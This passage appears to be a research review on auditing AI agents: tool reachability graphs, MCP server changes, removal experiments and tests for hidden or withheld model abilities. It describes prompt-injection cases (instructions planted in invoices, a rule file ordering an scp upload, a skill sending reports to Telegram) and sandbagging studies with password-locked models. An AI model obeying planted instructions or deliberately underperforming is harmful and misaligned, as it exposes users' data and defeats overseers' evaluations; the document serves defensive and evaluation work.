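The first rule gives two arrows from the invoice reader, one to the supplier lookup (the supplier number) and one to the email sender (the text). The second rule adds an arrow from the supplier lookup to the bank-details editor, because an edit code inside the supplier record kept reappearing in the editor's input during the trial runs. No arrow leads to the payment recall, because no other tool returns a payment reference.

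An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice enters at the invoice reader. From there the arrows lead to the supplier lookup, the email sender and, through the lookup, the bank-details editor. The email sender and the editor are two of the three high-risk tools, so the blast radius is 67%. Removing the supplier lookup, which is harmless in itself, would cut the path to the editor and reduce the blast radius to 33%. Reviewers who ranked the tools one by one would have put the lookup near the bottom of their list.

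The missing arrow to the payment recall does not rule out an attack, because an attacker who already knew a payment reference could write it into the invoice, and the agent could copy it from there. Broader data types would add this path to the graph, since the invoice text and the payment reference would both count as text, but they would also link many unrelated tools.

Luo and colleagues checked the method on 200 random combinations of allowed tools and entry points, drawn from simulated environments with 160 tools in all. The graph covered 93.8% of the tools that were reachable in the tests. It also listed an average of 0.7 tools too many, mostly because two data types matched where the connection made no sense. In all seven misses, the agent had passed on a credential in ordinary language. If one tool returns "the code is the year followed by 77" and the agent works out 202677 and enters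 it in a second tool, the second rule finds no match because that number never appeared in the first tool's output.

These results depend on which paths the test runs took. If no run took a real path, the comparison would count that path as an error in the graph. The simulated tools also returned a narrower range of results than real ones would, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so a live system may contain paths that neither the graph nor the tests revealed.

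### Lists that go out of date

A list of what a system can reach may go out of date after it is compiled. Suppose the company approves an accounting server with ten tools, and a month later the server's developer adds an eleventh that issues refunds. If the agent's software loads the server's full list of tools at the start of each session, the agent can issue refunds from then on, though nobody at the company approved this. Such a change may also be a deliberate attack. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes the "rug pull", in which a server changes its behaviour after passing an audit.

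Servers change a great deal over their lifetimes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%, and the average number of tools per server had grown. Adding a tool was among the most common changes. These servers averaged 18 versions each, so they were probably more actively developed than most.

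The official registry gives auditors little help in tracking such changes. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed in meaning or destination while their identifiers stayed the same. In most cases the developer had rewritten the description, which needn't affect what a system can reach. But 370 of the 8,900 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were probably routine, as Kraishan says, but a user's software cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

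Servers on the open internet are even less stable. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Those with the most serious problems were more likely to stay up, and only 9 of 41 became unreachable.

Defenders of listing reply that a list is manageable to keep current because most servers rarely change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 registry entries over 89 days. About three-quarters of the entries observed often enough to judge never changed, and 11.9% changed within 30 days. This is consistent with the registry census, because the 51.1% of multi-version servers that changed in some way are only 21% of all servers (4,547 of 21,643).

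Bharti recommends keeping a *hash* of each description, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The auditor rechecks an entry as soon as its hash changes, and periodically sweeps the whole catalogue for new entries. Focusing on the servers that changed most in the past works badly by comparison, since rechecking the top 5% would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. The hash method creates little work. At the rates in the study, a company with 20 typical servers would see a new description about once every 25 days, and some change to a registry entry every three or four days.

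However, the study covered only registry descriptions of at most 100 characters, not the tool lists that servers send to agents. A company that wants to catch the refund tool has to apply the same method to those lists. It can store a hash of each approved list, compare it with a hash of the list the server sends at the start of every session, and withhold any new or altered tool until someone reviews it. The reviewer then has to examine only the changes.

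Even this check would miss a tool whose behaviour changes while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to a set of tools over 77 days. The answers from one tool, which makes recommendations about AWS, drifted steadily from the originals and reached the top of the study's difference scale by day 55, although the version number did not change. Changed answers give the auditor a reason to run the dynamic tests again, but they don't necessarily mean wider reach, since a weather tool's answers change every day. In an experiment with 16 tasks and a server that had turned hostile, checking the tools at the time of use reduced the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%.

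### False links and unpredictable agents

False links waste a reviewer's time, and more tools create more chances for them. The usual reply is that a missed link does more harm than a false one. Checking an extra 0.7 tools takes a few minutes, and the auditor can test a doubtful link by running the two tools in sequence. A missed path to the bank-details editor could cost the company a payment.

That reply works only while the graph separates some tools from others. With every tool enabled, the worst entry point in the tests by Luo and colleagues had a blast radius of 100%, meaning that every high-risk tool was within reach. The reviewer could have learned the same thing from a plain list of high-risk tools. The graph becomes useful when the company compares smaller sets of tools, because two sets of the same size can have very different blast radii.

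Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) make a more general objection to static review in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They argue that nobody can determine in advance which tools an agent will call or in what order, because the agent decides as it goes and tries another route when one fails. They work for companies that sell security and compliance products, but their point is sound. It is a stronger objection to predicting an agent's behaviour than to listing what it can reach, since a reachability graph covers every order in which the agent could follow the arrows.

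Errico and colleagues also stress that the danger often comes from a combination of systems. An agent that can read private data, receives content from outsiders and can send information out gives an attacker everything needed to steal the data, even if each connection is reasonable alone. The invoice agent does all three: it can read the accounts, it receives suppliers' invoices, and it can send information out through its document fetcher. Auditing each server separately would miss the combination, so the list has to cover the whole agent.

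The graph also has to cover more than tools. A graph made only of tools might have an arrow from the file reader to the document fetcher, but it would not show that the settings file contains a payment key or that the bank would accept it. The auditor would have to search the files that the file reader can open for credentials, then add each credential and the service that accepts it to the graph.

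## Removing access to see whether it was needed

An agent needs a tool if it would fail at its task without it. A reviewer can't learn this from a list of what the agent can reach, or from a log, which covers only what the agent did while it had the tool. Researchers who study agent permissions therefore run the agent in a test environment, take some access away, and see whether it still completes the same task. Luo and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach. They argue that calling a tool necessary is a claim about cause and effect, which a count of calls can't establish.

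Experiments that remove access work better with agents than with people. To find out whether its clerks need the staff directory, a company would have to withdraw it and wait for complaints. With an agent, it can process the same invoice a hundred times with the directory and a hundred times without, restoring the test environment after each run. The tester also decides which runs include the tool, whereas in ordinary logs the agent decides when to use it. If the agent searches the web mainly when an invoice is hard to match, comparing logged runs with and without a search also means comparing hard invoices with easy ones.

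### Tools that agents use without needing them

The experiments matter most if agents often use access they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measured this in 544 scenarios. Each offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the narrow ones. Temporary failures, such as dropped connections, led even cautious models to switch to broad tools. GPT-5.2 began with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

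Iskandar and Gamez (2026), who work for the software company Foam, found a similar pattern in debugging in *Eta Given Delta*. They gave agents 25 tasks that involved repairing faulty programs. The agents could consult three read-only sources through MCP: the program's logs, the developers' chat and a project tracker. When the researchers removed the tracker and the chat, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 9 tasks instead of 8, although it had called the tracker 76 times, almost as often as the logs (79), and the chat 49 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9 either way. After the researchers removed the logs as well, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 6 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 5.

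With only 25 tasks, chance could produce a difference of three or four. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the tracker and chat help a little, and it is only modest evidence that the logs help. Iskandar and Gamez also did not remove the tools that change files, because they expected the agents to fail without them.

### Defining and estimating necessity

Luo and colleagues define the necessity of a tool *t* for a task, given a set *S* of other tools, as a difference between two probabilities:

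Necessity of *t* = P(success with *S* and *t*) − P(success with *S* but without *t*)

Suppose the invoice agent handles 94 of 100 test invoices correctly with all 40 tools. Without the tool that looks up purchase orders, it handles only 3 correctly, so that tool's necessity is 0.91. Without web search, it handles 93 correctly, so web search's necessity is 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from chance in 100 runs.

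The result of removing a tool depends on which other tools the agent has. If the agent can find a supplier's number in either of two databases, each database's necessity is near zero while the other is available and high once the other is removed. A complete answer would therefore require testing every combination of tools. Forty tools have 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and each would take several runs per task.

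Luo and colleagues instead test a small number of combinations and train a model to predict the rest:

1. Run each task once with every tool available.
2. Choose a task and a set of tools to try next. The choice favours sets for which the model's prediction is uncertain, sets with many high-risk tools, and sets that leave most tools out.
3. Restore the environment, run the task with only those tools, and record whether it succeeds.
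4. Retrain the model, which takes the text of the task and the set of tools and estimates the probability of success. Then return to step 2 until the budget of runs is spent.

Step 2 favors small sets because the company hopes to leave the agent with 13 tools, and removing one tool per run gives little information about what happens when 27 are missing. The training also builds in the assumption that an extra tool never makes success less likely, which reduces the number of runs the model needs.

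The researchers applied the method to three public sets of simulated tasks, with a total of 325 tasks and 160 tools: AgentDojo (76 tasks), τ-bench (165) and ToolEmu (84). They allowed 512 runs for each set of tasks, including one initial run of each task with every tool available. On τ-bench, this left 347 runs for testing restricted sets of tools, or about two per task. The model's predictions about a task therefore depend mostly on runs of other tasks.

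### Call counts compared with experiments

To check the predictions, Luo and colleagues collected 5,312 further results. Some came from runs with one or two tools removed, and others from runs in which the agent kept only 20% to 40% of its tools. They then compared six ways of predicting which tools the agent needed:

| Method | Accuracy, one or two tools removed | Accuracy, most tools removed | Test runs used |
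|---|---|---|---|
| Call frequency | 66.8% | 55.4% | 0 |
| Asking a language model | 72.1% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Tracing connections between tools | 76.4% | 66.2% | 0 |
| Shapley sampling | 83.5% | 75.3% | 6,144 |
| Learned model, random choice of runs | 85.2% | 76.8% | 1,024 |
| Learned model, selective choice of runs | 88.7% | 81.4% | 512 |

Shapley sampling averages the difference a tool makes across many sets of tools. When most tools were gone, call frequency was little better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. It erred in both directions, as the log reviewer did in the invoice example. Only 61.5% of the cases it marked as necessary were actually necessary, and it missed about a quarter of the necessary ones.

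The operations assistant described earlier used its command-line terminal in 31% of runs, and a rule based on call frequency marked the terminal as necessary, although the assistant could do without it. In the experiments, the assistant succeeded in 93% of runs with all its tools, but in only 5% without the tool that reads cloud files and 8% without the one that creates bug reports. Removing any one of the terminal, the email sender or the tool that deletes cloud files made no measurable difference. The researchers made 64 restricted runs for this type of task, which is enough to detect a fall from 93% to 5% but not a loss of two or three percentage points, so the terminal may still help slightly.

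Better predictions also led to better sets of tools. With full access, agents had an average of 45.7 tools and completed 79.4% of tasks. With the sets chosen by experiment, they had 9.9 tools and completed 78.2%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the experiments with call counts and changed nothing else, task completion fell to 69.5% and the blast radius from the worst entry point rose from 15.9% to 31.2%.

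### Testing one permission at a time

*Aletheia* presents a simpler test, with no learned model, for coding agents. These agents often read a software project's *rule files*, which describe its conventions and procedures. An attacker who can edit a rule file can plant instructions in it, so the test checks whether a given programming task requires the permissions requested in the file.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function from `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The project's rule file tells the agent to upload a file named `artifact.tar` to an outside computer before it finishes, using a copying program called scp. If the agent did both, the renamed function would still work, and a developer who tested only the code would not notice the upload. The method looks for it in four steps:

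1. A language model translates the rule file's requests into separate permissions. The upload takes three: reading `artifact.tar`, running scp, and connecting to the outside computer.
2. The agent does the renaming with all three permissions, plus a fixed baseline that lets it edit the code.
3. The agent does the renaming three more times from the original code, each time without a different one of the three permissions. The rule file stays the same throughout, so the runs differ only in what the agent is able to do.
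4. Automatic tests check the code from each run. The new name must work, the old one must be gone, and the function must return the same results as before.

If the code passes its tests both with and without the connection to the outside computer, the renaming didn't require that connection, and the method flags the rule file as suspicious. Someone independent of the rule file has to write the tests, because otherwise an attacker could write tests that pass only if the upload happens.

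The method also has to confirm that removing a permission closed some access, because permissions can overlap. Suppose the rule file also included permission to read the whole project folder. The agent could then still open `artifact.tar` after losing its separate permission to read that file, so a successful run would be no evidence that it could manage without the file. The program therefore compares everything the agent could do in the two runs and ignores the result unless the second run allowed strictly less.

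A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Aletheia* notes that an agent may fail without a permission because it chose a poor plan or ran out of turns, so under its method a failure never establishes that the permission was necessary. To establish need, a tester has to repeat the runs and compare success rates, as Luo and colleagues do.

The method flagged all 314 attack rules in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Checking a harmless rule took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22.

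The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that running the agent helped. All 399 rules were tested on the same renaming task, which requires nothing beyond the baseline, and the method can flag a rule only if the rule requests something outside the baseline. Comparing each rule's requests with the baseline would therefore have caught the same 314 attacks without running the agent, though perhaps with more false alarms. A fairer trial would include tasks that require some of the requested permissions, such as publishing a finished program. The paper acknowledges that it used one task and one model, GPT-5.5, and that a permission with no use in renaming may serve other legitimate work.

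*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that the runs add something. It studies *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Its program runs a skill on a task, then runs it again with one action removed or disabled. The program flags the action if the task still succeeds or if the user's request never authorised the action. One skill in the study records and charts a user's working sessions, but also sends the resulting report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram.

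On 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them harmless, the program missed 5 of the 100 excessive skills and raised 6 false alarms. When the researchers used a language model instead of the runs to decide which actions were necessary, the program missed 18 excessive skills and raised 25 false alarms. They then applied the full method to 68,312 public skills and flagged 6,590, about 10%.

### Substitutes that hide one another

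The most obvious weakness of removing one thing at a time is that two substitutes can each appear unnecessary. *Aletheia* gives the example of two editing tools, either of which can rename a function. The agent succeeds when either one is removed, but may fail when both are. Each result is correct for the run that produced it, and the paper claims only to identify permissions that are individually unnecessary.

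When two tools can substitute for each other, the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives credit to both. It averages the difference a tool makes over every order in which the tools could be added. If an agent has two editors and needs only one, whichever is added first makes the full difference and the second makes none. Each editor therefore has a value of one half, instead of the zero found by removing it alone. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies this measure to agents' tools. For a single request to an agent with eight tools, the method took about 130 runs, roughly half of the 256 possible combinations. Testing the same fraction for 40 tools would take about 550 billion runs, so a tester would have to sample a much smaller fraction.

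The scores also don't measure exactly whether a tool was needed. Horovicz measures how closely the agent's answer resembles the one it gives with all its tools, so a different but equally good answer lowers the score. Horovicz also concedes that the scores don't directly measure how tools work together, so a company that saw a score of one half for each editor couldn't tell that it can remove either one but not both.

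Luo and colleagues address the problem by testing large removals directly and by giving their model a structure that can learn which tools replace or depend on each other. This helps, but accuracy still fell by 7.3 percentage points when most tools were removed, and it was lowest on ToolEmu (84.3%), where the substitutions are most complex.

A simpler precaution is to test the planned removals together. If 27 of the invoice agent's 40 tools each seem unnecessary when removed alone, the company can rerun every test task with only the other 13. If a task that used to succeed now keeps failing, some of the removed tools were probably substitutes for each other, and the company has to restore at least one.

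### Tasks that nobody included in the test

The experiments can reveal only what the agent needs for the tasks in the test set. If the set contains no tax return and no misdirected payment, the invoice agent will pass the tests without the tax-filing tool or the payment-recall tool. The company would then make the same two mistakes as the reviewer who relied on 90 days of logs.

The same problem arises in *debloating*, the automatic removal of code that a program's users don't need. Some debloating programs, such as Chisel, repeatedly delete pieces of code and rerun a set of tests to see whether the program still works. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of eight debloaters with versions of 11 programs that the researchers trimmed by hand. The debloaters that relied on test runs removed up to 94% of the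 code that should have stayed. They often deleted error-handling code, because tests rarely trigger it. Tests would rarely trigger the payment-recall tool either, since the agent needs it only after something has gone wrong.

A tester, unlike a log reviewer, doesn't have to wait for a rare event. The company can add a tax return and a misdirected payment to the test set today, but only if someone thinks of them. Wu and colleagues find test cases more systematically by tracing the possible paths through a skill's instructions and code, then having a language model write a user request for each path. The requests triggered 249 of 261 paths. When the researchers wrote requests from only a general description of each skill, the program missed 24 of the 100 excessive skills instead of 5. The method relies on a skill's workflows being written down, and no such list exists for an agent that takes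 any request an employee types.

Wu and colleagues also show that an action that is unnecessary for one task may be needed for another. They deleted every action that their program had confirmed as excessive for at least one task, then tried 249 legitimate tasks. The agent completed only 144. When they instead kept each action available for the tasks that needed it, the agent completed all 249. Auditors who report that an action is unnecessary therefore have to specify the task, as they do when they report that an action is needed.

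Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a stable mix of tasks. They group similar tasks and give each group its own set of tools. If the system can't confidently place a new task in a group, it grants only the tools that the two most likely groups share and asks the user to approve the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. They expect these approval requests to become the main burden on users if many new kinds of task arrive before anyone repeats the experiments.

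### Test environments and changing models

A company can't safely run these experiments on its live accounts, so the results depend on how closely the test environment resembles them. Luo and colleagues concede that an agent may need more tools in practice than the experiments suggest, because simulated tools return a narrower range of results. Their operations assistant could work without a terminal because cloud storage held a copy of the deployment logs. If that copy were an hour out of date in a live system, the assistant might miss a release that had just failed. The accuracy figures don't measure this risk, because the researchers checked their predictions in the same simulated environments.

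Outside services are especially hard to reproduce. Wu and colleagues gave their test agents simple invented files and code projects, and they note that this may not extend to specialised data or to services that require a login. The invoice agent depends on both. Its test environment would need a realistic imitation of the bank, with payments that fail, arrive late or go to the wrong account. Whoever built the environment would work from the inventory, which does not list the stray payment key, so the environment would probably lack the key and the test could not cover its removal.

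The results may also stop being valid when the company changes the model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating the need for a tool as a fixed property of the task, when it also depends on what the model can do unaided. For example, a model that adds reliably doesn't need a calculator. The company should therefore repeat the tests after each change of model. Luo and colleagues report that overall success varied little between four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but models with the same overall success rate can still need different tools.

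### When an extra tool does harm

Giving a model an extra tool can make its answers worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first with no tools and then with one tool that was related to the subject but couldn't answer the question. For example, a model that could look up the current weather had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

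The models could mostly still answer correctly without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tools, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in just 7.8% of trials. Someone reviewing the logs would see a rarely used tool and have no reason to suspect that it affects the other answers.

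Luo and colleagues say such a tool has negative necessity, because the model succeeds more often without it. A tester who removes the tool and compares success rates would find this immediately. The learned model is likely to miss it, because its training penalises any prediction that an extra tool lowers success. Luo and colleagues concede that this penalty hides real cases of negative necessity, but describe them as few.

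The number of unused tools it takes to hurt an agent's performance probably depends on the model. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost nothing, and adding one sentence about the tool's scope to Flash-Lite's instructions raised its score from 23.4% to 64.4%. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded less often once they had more than 300 tools to choose from, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance. Removing idle tools might therefore improve the work of an agent that runs on one of the weaker models, even if no attacker ever tried to use those tools.

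## Telling an unused ability from a latent or absent one

Logs, lists and removal experiments all deal with things outside the model. The model's own abilities need a different kind of test, because no administrator granted them and no inventory lists them. The invoice agent's logs show that it never called its payment-recall tool, but they have no entry for the many things the agent could have done if someone had asked.

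Evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities treat an ability's absence from the logs as almost no evidence about whether the model has it. Logs reflect what users asked for, and an accounts department asks for the same few things every day. The quality of an answer can also depend on who asks. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Logs from those users would understate what the models could do for others.

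*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) compared what models write by default with what they can write on request. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote 50 short stories and 50 pieces of advice about everyday difficulties, such as a looming deadline. No problem in the 300 texts went away through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without an ordinary cause. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such endings, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 attempts.

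Shigemura interprets the result as suppression, but it may only mean that none of the original prompts called for a miracle. The models were never told that supernatural elements were welcome, and listing miraculous endings is easier than writing a story around one. One person classified all 300 texts and counted doubtful cases as ordinary. Still, the models never displayed the ability in those texts, but did when asked a plain question.

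### Four explanations for one log

Suppose the company wants to know whether its invoice agent could write a fake invoice that would pass the company's own checks. It has never done so in 3,000 sessions. There are four possible explanations:

1. The ability is unused, because nobody has asked for a fake.
2. The ability is latent, and would appear only with worked examples, a better document tool or some further training.
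3. The model withholds the ability. It could write a convincing fake, but it refuses or deliberately writes a poor one. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*.
4. The ability is absent.

In all four cases, the log would show the same 3,000 sessions of matching invoices with purchase orders, using the same 14 tools. Even a recorded failure would rule out only the first explanation. If an employee once asked for a sample fake for a fraud-awareness course and the agent produced a bad one, it may have needed better instructions, it may have held back, or it may not know how. A deliberately poor answer is harder to recognise than an open refusal because it looks like an honest mistake.

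The company needs to know which explanation is right because the risks differ. An attacker could trigger an unused ability today by hiding text in a supplier's invoice. A latent ability becomes a danger when someone improves the agent's instructions or tools. If the model withholds abilities, the company can't trust the model's other test results either.

### What counts as being able to do something

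The difference between a withheld ability and an absent one depends on what "able" means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of action: a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Their full definition has three parts. A model can do a task if

- there is some set of conditions, such as a prompt and settings, in which
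- the following holds reliably across many examples of the task:
- if aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds.

The first part allows for a model that succeeds with one prompt and fails with another. The second excludes luck, since a program that printed random words would sometimes print a right answer. The third excludes coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer of 57 is not evidence that it can add.

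Trying is hard to define for a model, which may have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin avoid the question of intentions by looking at how the output responds to changes in the input. A model counts as trying to add if its answer changes when the sum changes, say from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and stays the same when only the wording changes, say to "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that was told to output 57 fails the first condition. An evaluator can apply this test to each output, discard those that weren't attempts, and calculate the success rate from the rest. If few outputs remain, the result is weak evidence for or against the ability.

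The definition explains why users can often undo safety training with a clever prompt. The training makes a model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but usually leaves it just as able to write it when it tries.

The test works less well for sandbagging. A model could hide its skill at arithmetic by making every sum one too high. It would answer 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the questions were worded. It would meet both conditions, so it would appear to be trying to add and failing. Harding and Sharadin could reply that "add, then add one" explains the answers better. But an evaluator would have to think of that explanation, and less regular errors would give no such clue. Harding and Sharadin accept that a test of behaviour can't settle every case and that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model.

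Another problem arises if training works so well that no prompt can make the model try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment, borrowed from the philosophical literature, that counts only actions practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of taking.

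A model's general abilities can differ from its abilities in a particular deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every fake invoice before it left the agent, the model could still write one, but the deployed system could not send it. An auditor should report both results, because the company might later replace the filter.

### Asking directly, then giving more help

The simplest test is to ask the system to use the ability. The auditor sets up a copy of the deployment with the same model, instructions and tools, requests a fake invoice in several wordings, and runs the results through the company's checks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) recommends identifying the system under test separately from its operational context, which includes its settings, tools and computing budget. Without a record of both, nobody can tell which deployments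 the result applies to.

If the agent succeeds, the ability is unused and the auditor can stop. If it fails, the auditor gives it more help, such as worked examples in the prompt, an instruction to reason step by step, or a tool for laying out documents. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples mainly lead the model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

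A prompt can give so much help that it supplies the ability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues use the example of translation from French, where a prompt can fairly tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, the auditor shouldn't give the invoice agent a finished forgery with only the amount left blank.

Prompting is also erratic. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer questions wrongly and then tried to recover their true performance. The table gives the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the share after training a small add-on to the model.

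| Model | No help | Five worked examples in the prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 74% |

Worked examples restored much of Qwen's performance, made Mistral's worse, and did little for the other two. An auditor who tried only this technique on Mistral or Llama might have concluded that the model had very little knowledge.

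A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, so a score well below that is suspicious in itself. On another multiple-choice test, ARC-Challenge, Llama scored 6.5% without help. Unless it was failing to answer in the required format, it must have recognised many of the correct answers in order to avoid them. Mistral's 24% on MMLU is not suspicious in itself, because it is close to what guessing would produce.

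### Training on a few examples

If prompts and tools fail, the auditor can *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on examples of the task. To test how well this draws out hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues used *password-locked models*, which perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. They could measure a model's true level with the password, then see how close fine-tuning came to that level without it.

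The tests covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is only a letter and gives the model little to learn from. On explanations of code errors, performance after fine-tuning never reached the level that the password unlocked.

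The examples also had to be good. When the researchers took them from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their true level. This is a problem when testing abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that such a test supports weaker claims than it might seem to.

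An auditor who can't write good answers but can recognise them can use reinforcement learning instead. The model produces many answers, and the training reinforces the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining code errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model gave so few correct answers at first that there was little to reinforce. A model that initially produced random text made no progress.

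Fine-tuning doesn't always recover more than prompting, though it is usually considered the stronger test. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked versions of a Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. The two versions scored 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt, but averaged only 28% and 18% after the whole model was fine-tuned. This may be partly because short answers are hard to learn from.

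Results can also vary widely between training runs. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to answer wrongly, then fine-tuned all of the model in five separate runs. Its MMLU scores averaged 64%, with a spread of about 19 points either way. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, and an auditor should repeat the training and keep the best prompting result for comparison.

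### Examining activations

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An auditor who has the model's files can examine its activations with a *probe*, a small program trained to detect one property from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to test whether models encode what a request requires. They classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one meets all three conditions. The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others, using four models with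 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The probes were correct on all three questions for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. When the researchers prompted the same models for the answers, with four examples, the models were correct on all three for only 54% to 69%.

Simple classifiers without access to the activations scored 83% to 86%, so much of the information was available from the wording alone. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, those classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%, while the probes scored 58% to 62%. The activations therefore seem to contain information beyond the surface wording, although the probes also made many mistakes on these requests.

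The comparison with the models' stated answers is uneven, because the probes learned from 1,600 examples and the models were given four. Choo and colleagues note that other prompts or training might close the gap. They didn't test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool. Even a very accurate probe wouldn't show that the agent can do the task, because a model may represent that a request requires a bank payment without being able to make one.

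An auditor gets stronger evidence by changing the activations and seeing whether performance improves. Niyigaba and colleagues did this with *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one piece of text to another. They measured how closely the activity of each pair of heads varied together when the model answered honestly and when it answered wrongly as instructed. Heads that normally worked as a group were less closely linked when the model answered wrongly, in all four models and with four ways of forming the groups.

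The researchers then switched off the heads whose links had weakened most. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off randomly chosen heads, and it lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. On Llama, it raised the five-shot MMLU score from 20% to 47%. But the researchers knew which prompt made the model hold back, so they could compare the two states. An auditor who only suspects sandbagging can't make that comparison.

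### Looking for models that hold back

The most realistic trial of these methods is a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Cedar and Oak were password-locked. Baobab, Maple and Yew were not sandbagging, but Baobab and Maple had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors also had a small reference model that they knew was not sandbagging.

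In the first round, the auditors had 160 hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They correctly identified Cedar as dishonest and cleared Maple, but wrongly cleared Oak, which they had suspected in the first round. This left them with two of the five models classified correctly.

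| Method | Models that held back | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar; raised some suspicion of Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Cedar improved less than some honest models; Oak improved by 8 points | Often improved as much |
| Probes for deception | Clear signal for Cedar; no useful signal for Oak | False alarms for Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one example from the same test | Restored full performance in both | Some improved by about 10 points |
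| Training on an example from a different test | Improved Cedar, but not Oak | Reference model also improved |
| Training not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement |

Some of these results come from work after the game, when the auditors knew the answers. During the game, they ran out of time to train Oak on the computer-security puzzles where it held back. They found afterwards that training on a single example would have raised its score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to reveal that it was holding back.

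An auditor can easily mistake an absent ability for a withheld one, as the auditors did with the model Yew. Yew was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, and they rated Yew 95% likely to be sandbagging. Transcripts were more useful in an earlier practice game with simpler models, in which the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

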